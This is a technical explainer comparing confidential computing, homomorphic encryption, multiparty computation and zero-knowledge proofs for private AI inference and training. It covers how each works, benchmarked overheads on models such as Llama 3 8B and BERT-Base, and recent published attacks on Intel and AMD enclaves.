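# Confidential computing compared with homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation for AI

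## How the four techniques protect a computation and what each asks the user to trust

Confidential computing, fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation are ways to process data on a machine without letting its operator read the data. Zero-knowledge proofs instead let someone who did not run a computation check that the result is correct. All four matter for AI because most people use large models on computers that belong to someone else. A user sends a prompt to a data centre, where a program combines it with the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) and returns an answer. Running a trained model like this is called inference.

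The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (version 1.3, 2022), a white paper from the industry body that promotes hardware enclaves, distinguishes data at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Companies routinely encrypt data in the first two states, but data in use is harder to protect. For neural networks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference is mostly matrix multiplication, and an ordinary processor needs the actual values of the inputs and weights to multiply them. The prompt, the generated text and the weights therefore sit in memory in readable form while the model runs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), this could expose them to the host's operating system, the software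 that manages its virtual machines, another customer with enough privileges, or a person with physical access.

The two secrets in an AI computation often have different owners. The user wants to hide the prompt, and the company that trained the model wants to hide the weights, perhaps from the cloud provider that hosts them. A technique can protect one secret but not the other.

### Trusted execution environments

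The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as "the protection of data in use" through computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside it or change the data or code. The consortium's white paper requires hardware because an attacker who controls the layer beneath any software can compromise that software.

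Suppose a user wants to ask a model on a rented server a medical question. When the server starts, the processor isolates part of the machine. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine, so the host's operating system can run it but cannot see inside it. An operator also cannot use debugging tools to step through the program inside the virtual machine.

A TEE also encrypts memory. The Communications of the ACM article *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* describes a unit on the chip that encrypts everything leaving the processor for main memory and decrypts it on the way back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The cores still compute on unencrypted data, which is why a TEE is so much faster than the cryptographic methods below.

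Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area must include them. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU boots into a protected state, and traffic between the CPU and GPU, and between GPUs, is encrypted. Accounts differ on whether data stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing vendor and take the security guarantee as given, say they do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that decrypt the data and keep them readable in private memory, protected only by isolation.

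The user relies on measurement and attestation to find out which program is running inside the protected environment. The hardware computes hashes of the loaded software, which are short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the program. The user's device then sends a random challenge, and the hardware returns a report containing the fingerprints and the challenge, signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The device checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the program it expects, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report. On a GPU server, the device checks two reports, one from Intel's hardware and one from NVIDIA's.

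The last step is the release of keys. The signed report can include a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE, and the user encrypts the prompt with that public key. Similarly, a key-management service holds the key that decrypts the weights and releases it only after checking the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the provider decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to the TEE. The provider can then read every prompt, even though the model runs in a TEE.

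Users of an enclave must still trust both its program and its hardware. Attestation identifies a program without showing that it is harmless, so a correctly attested enclave could still write prompts to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code and rebuild the program from it, since whoever controls the build could insert hidden code. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the user's trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or memory access. For example, the Confidential Computing Consortium describes a program that does an extra addition for every 1 in a secret key and none for a 0, which lets an observer work out the key from the program's power use. The consortium's white paper also excludes some attacks from its threat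 model, including long invasive work on the chip and tampering during manufacture. It aims to make spying on the enclave not "economically or logically viable", which is a much weaker goal than making it impossible.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The user sends an encrypted input, and the server produces an encrypted answer without ever holding the decryption key. Most encrypted AI inference uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers.

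Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, built such a system for Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-weight language model. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts these numbers, packing many into each ciphertext. It sends the server the ciphertexts and evaluation keys, which permit computation but not decryption. The server holds the weights unencrypted. It can add ciphertexts, multiply them by weights or by one another, and rotate the numbers packed inside them. After the last layer, it returns a ciphertext, which the user's device decrypts.

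Most of the difficulty comes from the small amount of noise that every operation adds to the ciphertext and from the limit on how many successive multiplications each ciphertext allows. Before reaching that limit, the server has to perform bootstrapping, a computationally demanding procedure that refreshes the ciphertext so that work can continue. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes bootstrapping as resetting the accumulated noise. That description is not quite accurate for CKKS, where bootstrapping restores the ciphertext's capacity for multiplications but, as Fan and colleagues point out, also introduces some approximation error.

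The other complication is that a neural network does more than add and multiply. Language models use a function called Softmax to turn a list of scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into positive shares that sum to one:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

CKKS has no exponential and no division. A polynomial, however, consists of nothing but additions and multiplications, so engineers replace each such function with a polynomial that stays close to it over some interval. The width of the interval turns out to be critical. For an interval of half-width $h$ and a permitted error $\tau$, Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound under which a polynomial of degree

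$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

is good enough, where $C$ and $s$ depend on how smooth the function is. Twice the interval means twice the degree, and a higher degree uses up more of the multiplication allowance. Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, and every number in a ciphertext goes through the same polynomial. Fan and colleagues therefore transform the weights beforehand to spread the large values out. They also add safety margins and range checks, since calibration on sample text cannot guarantee that every future prompt stays within the interval.

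The privacy of the prompt depends on the mathematical conjecture that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for any computer to solve. The user does not have to trust a chip maker. However, the scheme does not hide the weights from the server, and Fan and colleagues treat them as public.

### Secure multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. *JOCONDE D2.1 Technology Survey and Analysis* (Pullonen-Raudvere, Kisand and colleagues, 2024) identifies a Danish sugar-beet auction in 2008 as the first real use. MPC is usually built on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces.

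An owner can split the secret number 42 between two parties, A and B, using arithmetic modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits. The owner picks a random number, such as 617, and gives it to A. B gets 425, because 617 + 425 = 1,042, which reduces to 42. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret, because for any given share, each possible secret from 0 to 999 corresponds to exactly one value of the other share. To triple the secret, each party triples its own share. A gets 1,851, which reduces to 851, and B gets 1,275, which reduces to 275. The new shares add up to 1,126, which reduces to 126, the correct answer. The parties exchanged no messages during the calculation, and neither saw 42.

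This works because 3 is a public number. Multiplying two secrets is another matter. If $x = x_A + x_B$ and $y = y_A + y_B$, then

$$xy = x_A y_A + x_A y_B + x_B y_A + x_B y_B,$$

and the two middle terms each need a share from A and a share from B. The common remedy is a Beaver triple: random numbers $u$ and $v$ and their product $w$, which the parties hold as shares before the real data arrive. They jointly reveal $d = x - u$ and $e = y - v$, which are safe to publish because $u$ and $v$ are random, and use the identity

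$$xy = w + dv + eu + de.$$

With $x = 42$, $y = 7$, $u = 300$ and $v = 11$, the parties hold shares of $w = 300$ and reveal $d = 742$ and $e = 996$. Modulo 1,000, the four terms are 300, 162, 800 and 32, and their sum is 294, which equals 42 × 7. Each party can compute its share of that sum alone, but the parties must exchange messages to reveal $d$ and $e$, and they need a fresh triple for the next multiplication.

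Nonlinear functions need even more communication. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, but neither 617 nor 425 alone shows whether the hidden number is negative. Huang and colleagues describe two solutions. The parties can convert their shares into shares of individual bits and compute on those, which takes many rounds of messages, or they can use large single-use keys prepared in advance, which reduces the number of rounds. With either method, communication becomes the bottleneck when the parties are far apart.

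The servers should probably be far apart, because the data stays private only if they don't collude. If A and B combine their shares, 617 and 425, they recover 42 immediately. Huang and colleagues observe that independence is hard to guarantee when one provider runs the servers in the same building. Some protocols need an honest majority, while others protect a single honest party even if all the rest are dishonest. A user who takes part in the second kind needs to trust only themselves, though according to the Communications of the ACM article, protection this strong adds substantial overhead. MPC can hide the model's weights as well as the prompt if the model's owner secret-shares them too.

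### Zero-knowledge proofs

The three techniques above all concern who can read what. A user of a commercial model may also worry that the provider quietly answers with a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertises. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

In the procedure described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a cryptographic hash, that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each request, the provider returns the answer and a proof that it follows from the request and the committed weights. The user checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing about the weights.

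It may seem odd that a short proof can vouch for billions of multiplications. The trick is to test an equation at a random point. Say the provider claims that the product of an input matrix $X$ (with $a$ rows and $n$ columns) and a weight matrix $W$ (with $n$ rows and $b$ columns) is $Y$. If that is true, then for every number $z$

$$\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_i z^{ib}X_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_j z^{j}W_{kj}\Big) = \sum_{i,j} z^{ib+j}\,Y_{ij}.$$

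If any entry of $Y$ is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials in $z$ and agree for at most $ab-1$ values of $z$. A false $Y$ will therefore almost certainly fail the check when $z$ is chosen at random from an enormous range. The check needs on the order of $an + nb$ constraints instead of $anb$, and the surrounding proof system hides $W$.

Proofs of correct computation differ in what they prove. Wang represents all the model's parameters as integers because proof systems work over whole numbers. Commercial services run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, so Song argues that such a proof is about a stand-in for the model that actually served the user. Song's own system checks random samples of the real floating-point computation, but it proves only that the share of incorrect computation is below a published threshold.

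A proof of this sort does not hide the prompt from the provider, which has to run the model on the prompt to produce the proof. Song's threat model explicitly includes a provider that holds the user's data.

### What each technique leaves to trust

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi et al., 2026) uses a strict standard of privacy, under which only the client can read the prompt and the completion. By that standard, a zero-knowledge proof alone gives the user no privacy. The table gives the usual form of each technique.

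| Technique | Who can read the prompt | Who can read the weights | Is correctness checked? | What must hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE | The user and the attested program | The model's owner and the attested program | Partly: attestation identifies the program, not each result | The chip maker's keys, hardware and firmware are sound, and the program does not leak |
| FHE (CKKS) | The user only | The server | No | Lattice problems are hard |
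| MPC | The user only, unless too many parties collude | The owner only, if the weights are secret-shared | Only in protocols with malicious security | Non-collusion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The user and the provider | The provider only | Yes, for the exact statement proved | The proof system is sound, so nobody can prove a false statement |

The security of a protocol depends largely on how the other parties behave. Pullonen-Raudvere and colleagues distinguish an honest-but-curious party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, from a malicious one, which will do anything to break it. They also describe a "covert" party, which cheats only when it expects not to be caught. In the tripling example, a malicious A could report 852 instead of 851, which would make the result 127, and B could not detect the change. Protocols with malicious security detect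 such cheating, traditionally by making each party attach a zero-knowledge proof to every step. In many protocols, though, honest parties who detect cheating can only abort the computation.

The FHE system for Llama assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could run a different model on the encrypted prompt, and the answer would still decrypt normally. The Communications of the ACM article makes the same criticism of homomorphic encryption in general and again names zero-knowledge proofs as a computationally demanding remedy. TEEs assume a stronger attacker, who controls everything outside the enclave, and proof systems such as Song's assume a fully malicious provider that can retry without limit. MPC with malicious security already allows for the complete corruption of some parties, so a side channel on those parties' machines gives an attacker nothing new.

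None of the four techniques limits what the output itself reveals. According to the Communications of the ACM article, MPC hides everything "beyond what can be inferred from the function result", but sometimes the result reveals the whole input. For example, anyone who receives 126 and knows that the function tripled its input also knows that the input was 42. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* reports that language models frequently leak personal information in the text they generate. A model that has memorised a phone number from its training data can produce that number inside a flawless enclave or under encryption, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model had computed it correctly.

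## What controlled benchmarks show about speed and cost on AI models

Most of a TEE's overhead comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip. FHE and MPC add far more overhead because they change the arithmetic itself. In the benchmarks below, TEEs typically reduce a language model's speed by 1% to 40%, while FHE and MPC slow it down by orders of magnitude.

### Inference inside a TEE

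Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights entirely inside the TEEs of Intel CPUs (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). They report overheads of under 10% for throughput (tokens generated per second) and under 20% for latency (the wait for the next token). They tested both TDX and SGX, an Intel TEE that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. On one processor, the overhead was about 5–6% for SGX and 6–11% for TDX. A virtual machine with no security features had an overhead of 2–5%, so part of TDX's overhead comes from virtualization rather than encryption.

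TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% when a model ran across two processors, because the hardware encrypts the link between them and the drivers could not keep data in the nearest memory. The 70-billion-weight model needs two processors, and it ran slower than the researchers' target of one word every 200 milliseconds, about reading speed.

These percentages compare the same CPU with and without protection. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that, for two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, an unprotected CPU was 13 times slower than an unprotected GPU, and a CPU running TDX was 14 times slower. A company that moved from GPUs to a CPU-based TEE would lose much more speed from the change of processor than from the protection.

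On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4–8%, which shrank with longer prompts and larger batches (more requests processed together). *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15% for a 7-billion-weight model and 17.5% for a 30-billion-weight one, and requests took 21% and 27% longer. (The paper lists the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed.) The larger model also stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a company that extrapolates from light traffic could buy too few GPUs.

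Asad and Grunseid's tests on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs suggest why such results vary so much. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, changing only whether confidential computing was on. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, while systems running stock software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to two separate causes.

The first is a fixed cost per kernel submission. A kernel is a small program that the CPU sends to the GPU to run, and in confidential mode each submission crosses an encrypted control channel. That raises its cost from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, or about 12 microseconds extra. One step of text generation with a 9-billion-weight model took about 185 submissions in vLLM, a popular serving program, so

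$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}.$$

The measured step time did grow by about that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of kernels once and replay it with a single submission, which reduced the slowdown from 2.41 to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

Confidential mode also slows stock software by making the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU works on the next step during the copy. On an 8-billion-weight model, the wait reduced throughput by 34–39%. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background thread, the slowdown was around 1% or less in most tests. Those tests used a 72-billion-weight model, on which fixed delays matter less, so the comparison may slightly overstate the fix's benefit. But they also report that the fix cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to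 5.63, matching the unprotected speed.

The second overhead applies to all data sent between GPUs. Encryption takes 10–18% of the bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, and software cannot remove this overhead. The effect on users depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. A 229-billion-weight model lost about 3% of its throughput when spread over eight GPUs and 1.5% over four. The percentage loss is smaller for longer answers because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. With eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048.

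The paired design makes these vendor figures fairly convincing as measurements of speed, but security was not tested. The 1–3% is what an expert can achieve with patched software, and a customer who just rents a machine should probably expect closer to the 15–17.5% on Google's H100.

### Training inside a TEE

Training involves much more traffic between GPUs. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own examples. The GPUs then average their gradients, the proposed corrections to the weights. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that protection made each training step on four GPUs 8.68 times longer on average. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the step took 41.6 times longer.

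The GPUs pass their gradients around a ring, and every hop requires encryption and authentication by the sender and the reverse by the receiver. By the researchers' count, averaging one parcel of gradients among $n$ GPUs takes $4(n-1)$ of these security operations. GPT-2-XL sends 142 parcels per step, so with four GPUs the total is

$$4 \times 142 \times 3 = 1{,}704,$$

compared with 60 for ResNet-50, a small image model. Larger and therefore fewer parcels reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

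Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of only 10–13% on eight B200s, with models of about 41 and 43 billion weights. (It rose to 24% when they trained the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, since the arithmetic got faster and the encrypted traffic took up more of each step.)

Most of the difference probably comes from how the two systems encrypt traffic between GPUs. When Lee and colleagues did their work, NVIDIA had not released a driver that could protect several GPUs in one virtual machine, so they wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs as ordinary software. They checked this code against NVIDIA's real protection on a single GPU, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. By the time of the B200 tests, NVIDIA's platform had built-in encryption for NVLink.

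The slowdown also depends on how the work is divided among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid split each model across the GPUs instead of giving every GPU a full copy. When Lee and colleagues split the weights between two GPUs to train GPT-2-XL, their own slow encryption added only 21% overhead. The 41.6-fold slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current hardware, and was always close to a worst case.

### Inference with fully homomorphic encryption

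Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on one H100. This covers only the server's work up to the first token of the answer, not the preparation on the user's device. Replacing the model's nonlinear functions with polynomials raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted test, but the paper doesn't report perplexity under encryption, so the quality of the answers is uncertain. In three encrypted runs of one prompt, Themis produced the expected next token each time.

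In *SoK*, an FHE survey covering 20 CKKS-based systems, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) put the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at roughly a factor of 10,000. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed run an unmodified model and keep the entire prompt encrypted. They conclude that FHE now works on models with up to 8 billion weights but is still "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications".

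A rough sum shows how far apart FHE and TEEs are. If Themis is 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, the same prompt would take

$$\frac{366.4\ \text{s}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.04\ \text{s}$$

without encryption. A TEE with a 3% overhead would add about a millisecond, whereas FHE adds about six minutes. This is only an illustration, since the three numbers come from separate studies with different models and hardware.

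FHE is improving quickly, though. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed 128 private tokens with Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Compared with the same 0.04 seconds for ordinary inference, the single-GPU result would be about 2,600 times slower. Much of the progress comes from better software. The *THOR* paper reported 602 seconds on an A100 GPU for its FHE version of the small language model BERT-Base, and *TurboFHE* ran the same algorithm on an A100 in 24.6 seconds.

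Memory is another obstacle. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate that encrypted inference with Llama 3 8B needs 112 terabytes, mostly because the weights take up far more space once the server encodes them for use with ciphertexts. Their system uses repetition in the encoded weights to compress them about a hundredfold and processes a prompt in 43 seconds on several GPUs.

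Some researchers hope custom chips will make FHE practical. On small workloads, Jayashankar and colleagues' GPUs matched one proposed chip, CraterLake, and came within a factor of 2.3 of another, ARK. The fastest design in their comparison, which combines several chips, was 4.4 times faster than the GPUs. That speedup is small next to a gap of thousands of times, and Huang and colleagues knew of no such accelerator on the market.

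All these times are for reading a prompt, and writing an answer takes much longer. *Cachemir* (2026) describes an encrypted key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Even with this cache and a GPU, Llama 3 8B took 1.61 minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take more than five hours. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) reports that nobody has yet combined such a cache with encrypted embedding and encrypted token selection. A server would need all three to write a whole answer without the user's help.

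### FHE and MPC on equal terms

Most papers on FHE and MPC use different machines and models, so their results are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues ran both on the same type of GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, with BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights. They tested MPC with the two methods for nonlinear functions described earlier, bit conversion and large single-use keys. The table shows how many seconds each approach took to process one 128-token input. "Online" counts only the work after the input arrives, and "total" adds the preparation.

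| Network between the parties | FHE (estimate) | MPC with keys: online | MPC with keys: total | MPC with bit conversion: online | MPC with bit conversion: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow local (1 GB/s, 0.02 ms round trip) | 149 | 2.3 | 24 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Slow wide-area (70 MB/s, 70 ms) | 149 | 47 | 301 | 232 | 243 |
| Fast wide-area (50 GB/s, 70 ms) | 149 | 33 | 38 | 182 | 183 |

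The largest layer did not fit in the GPU's memory, so the researchers estimated the FHE figure by scaling up the time for a smaller layer. They also ran both MPC parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages.

MPC is much faster than FHE on a local network. On a wide-area network, the MPC parties spend most of their time waiting for messages. Bit conversion needs so many rounds that even a 700-fold increase in bandwidth only reduces its online time from 232 to 182 seconds. FHE avoids this waiting because the server computes alone.

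The ranking changes again when preparation time is included. The key-based variant looks fastest if the keys are already in place, but the parties can use each key only once. On the slow wide-area network, generating and delivering the keys takes about 250 seconds per input, which makes this variant the slowest of the three. A service with quiet periods could stockpile keys overnight, but a busy one would run out. In a test with a small image model, running out of keys reduced throughput from about 6 queries per second to 0.4.

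Batching raises MPC's throughput because the parties can send the messages for many inputs in the same round. On the fast wide-area network, going from 1 input to 128 raised online throughput 51-fold for the bit-conversion variant and 25-fold for the key-based variant. Batching did not help FHE, because a single input already filled the GPU's memory. MPC is therefore much better suited to analysing many documents at once than to running a chatbot that replies to one person.

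The techniques also differ in how much GPU memory and storage they need. For BERT-Base, Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest FHE layer alone needs 112 GB of GPU memory. Bit conversion needs 4 GB. The key-based variant needs less than 2 GB, plus about 17 GB of storage for keys.

The researchers price a GPU server at roughly $0.001 per second and data transfer on a fast network at $0.02 per gigabyte. At those rates, 149 seconds of FHE costs about 15 cents, and just sending 17 GB of keys costs about 34 cents. Doing the preparation overnight lets users avoid the delay but does not reduce the cost. Bit conversion moves less data and is sometimes the cheapest of the three.

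The FHE estimate in this comparison is already out of date. You et al. ran BERT-Base under FHE in 15.0 seconds on one H100, about a tenth of the estimated 149 seconds. The H100 is a more powerful GPU than the A6000, but a better GPU would do little to speed up MPC while the parties are waiting for messages. FHE is therefore probably now faster than both kinds of MPC for a single input over a wide-area network. MPC has also improved, but by less. On BERT-large, *FuseFSS* (2026) reports 26% lower online latency than Sigma, the system behind the key-based figures in the table.

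### Larger models and training under encryption

Few published MPC results cover large language models. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey, reports that PUMA was the first MPC system to run a 7-billion-weight model, taking about five minutes per token with three honest-but-curious parties. BumbleBee ran a model of the same size with two parties, but most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at BERT-sized models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) also gives reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic inference.

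Training is even harder, because the parties have to compute gradients as well as answers. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes the overhead of fine-tuning a language model directly in MPC as prohibitive and adjusts a prompt instead of the weights. But Xie (2026), in *VeilTune*, objects that existing secure methods show the data owner intermediate results at every step, which can reveal information about the model.

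Xie's own system calculates gradients entirely inside MPC, apparently for the first time with a pretrained language model. It leaves the public model's weights unchanged and trains only a small private add-on called a LoRA adapter. On one task, this was 26 times faster than training all the weights in MPC and needed 17 times less communication. The accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary training. The model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of the models that Asad and Grunseid trained inside a TEE. The FHE systems described above only run models that have already been trained.

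### Hardware, model size and attackers

None of these studies ran a TEE, FHE and MPC on the same machine with the same model. The gap between TEEs and the other two is three or four orders of magnitude, which is too large for any plausible difference in hardware to close. Comparisons between FHE and MPC are much less reliable, because the choice of GPU, network or software can reverse the result.

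Extrapolating from small models is also risky. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion weights inside a TEE, about fifty times the size of the largest models run under FHE. When Huang and colleagues moved from BERT-Tiny to BERT-Base, which needs about 55 times as much arithmetic, the time for FHE rose 37-fold. The online time for MPC on the slow wide-area network rose only seven- or eightfold, because so much of that time is spent waiting for messages. FHE's recent lead on BERT-Base may therefore not carry over to much larger models.

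Nobody attacked any of these systems during the tests. Lee and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, and Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that a machine loads when it starts. The times for the cryptographic systems Themis and PUMA do not include the work of detecting a server that cheats.

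## What attacks and deployed services show about trust in practice

Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's TEEs, several times with cheap home-made circuit boards. The incidents at commercial AI services that use TEEs had more ordinary causes, such as a missing password. FHE and MPC have few reported breaks, though they are also not widely used.

### Attacks on the memory bus

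A TEE encrypts data on the way to main memory, so anyone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory should see only ciphertext. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on this connection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer for less than 50 euros. It makes several addresses refer to the same memory location, which lets an attacker access protected data. It worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates whole virtual machines, on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap attack also targeted SGX on DDR4 but only monitored memory traffic. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay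 by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap needed less than $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes to extract a key that signs attestation reports.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and used it against SGX, TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Their equipment again cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system.

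The memory encryption is weak because it always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", an observer sees just two ciphertexts there and, after working out which is which, can read every later value. Chuang and colleagues used this repetition to recover an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked, and it would pass Intel's checks even if the software ran with no protection.

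The older version of SGX for PCs avoided the problem by varying the encryption with every write, but it could encrypt at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this protection in its server chips so that they could encrypt up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so the affected chips will always have the flaw.

A broken CPU TEE also undermines the GPU's attestation. NVIDIA's report shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The user relies on the attested program on the CPU to confirm that this GPU is the one processing the prompt. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Their test applications, including a front end for a language model, passed both checks while running outside any TEE.

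In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went beyond observing DDR5 memory traffic to interfering with it. An interposer built from $159 of parts makes the memory discard some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. Encryption does not detect this because old data still decrypt correctly. On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and made a machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's optional mode that attaches an integrity code to each piece of memory would prevent tampering with other customers' machines, but not the forged attestation.

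### Attacks through software

Some attacks in 2026 did not require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how an operator who controls the start-up firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can leave some of SEV-SNP's memory protections switched off. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich team could then read and change a protected machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. They tested only one processor, an AMD Zen 5, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

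*SKYFALL* describes a leak through the processor's cache. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although they had modified the machine to pause while the key was exposed. AMD has fixes for both Skyfall and Mior, but they reach customers through server makers. It planned to send those companies the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

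EPYC Milan, an older processor generation, has a more serious problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone who relies on a Milan chip's attestation reports therefore has to trust that nobody has extracted its seed.

Attestation can also fail when the chip is sound. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reported on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A user can check a legitimate server's attestation and still end up encrypting data to a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Private Processing, Meta's TEE-based AI service for WhatsApp.

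| Attack | Published | Needs physical access? | Technology affected | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Yes | SGX and SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Protected data |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Yes | SGX (DDR4) | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Yes | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
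| Milan seed extraction | May 2026 | No | SEV-SNP (EPYC Milan) | Root secret for attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Yes, briefly | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP (DDR5) | On TDX, private memory and forged attestation |
| Mior | November 2026 | No | SEV-SNP | Private memory and forged attestation |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | No | SEV-SNP | Processor state, including a disk key |

### Is physical access a fair test?

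Chip makers accept responsibility for software attacks like Mior, but not for interposer attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement maintained the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A later technical paper from Intel (2026) rates the protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and lists no protection against replaying old data, even in the stronger mode.

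The industry's own Confidential Computing Consortium defines the scope differently. It includes basic physical attacks, such as "bus and cache monitoring" and plugging attack devices into existing ports, and excludes long, invasive ones, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. WireTap and TEE.fail monitor a bus, so they seem to fall within that scope. DDRop is harder to place, because the consortium calls replay attacks a grey area that vendors treat differently. But the consortium's stated goal is to make attacks economically unviable, and an attack that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install is hard to describe that way.

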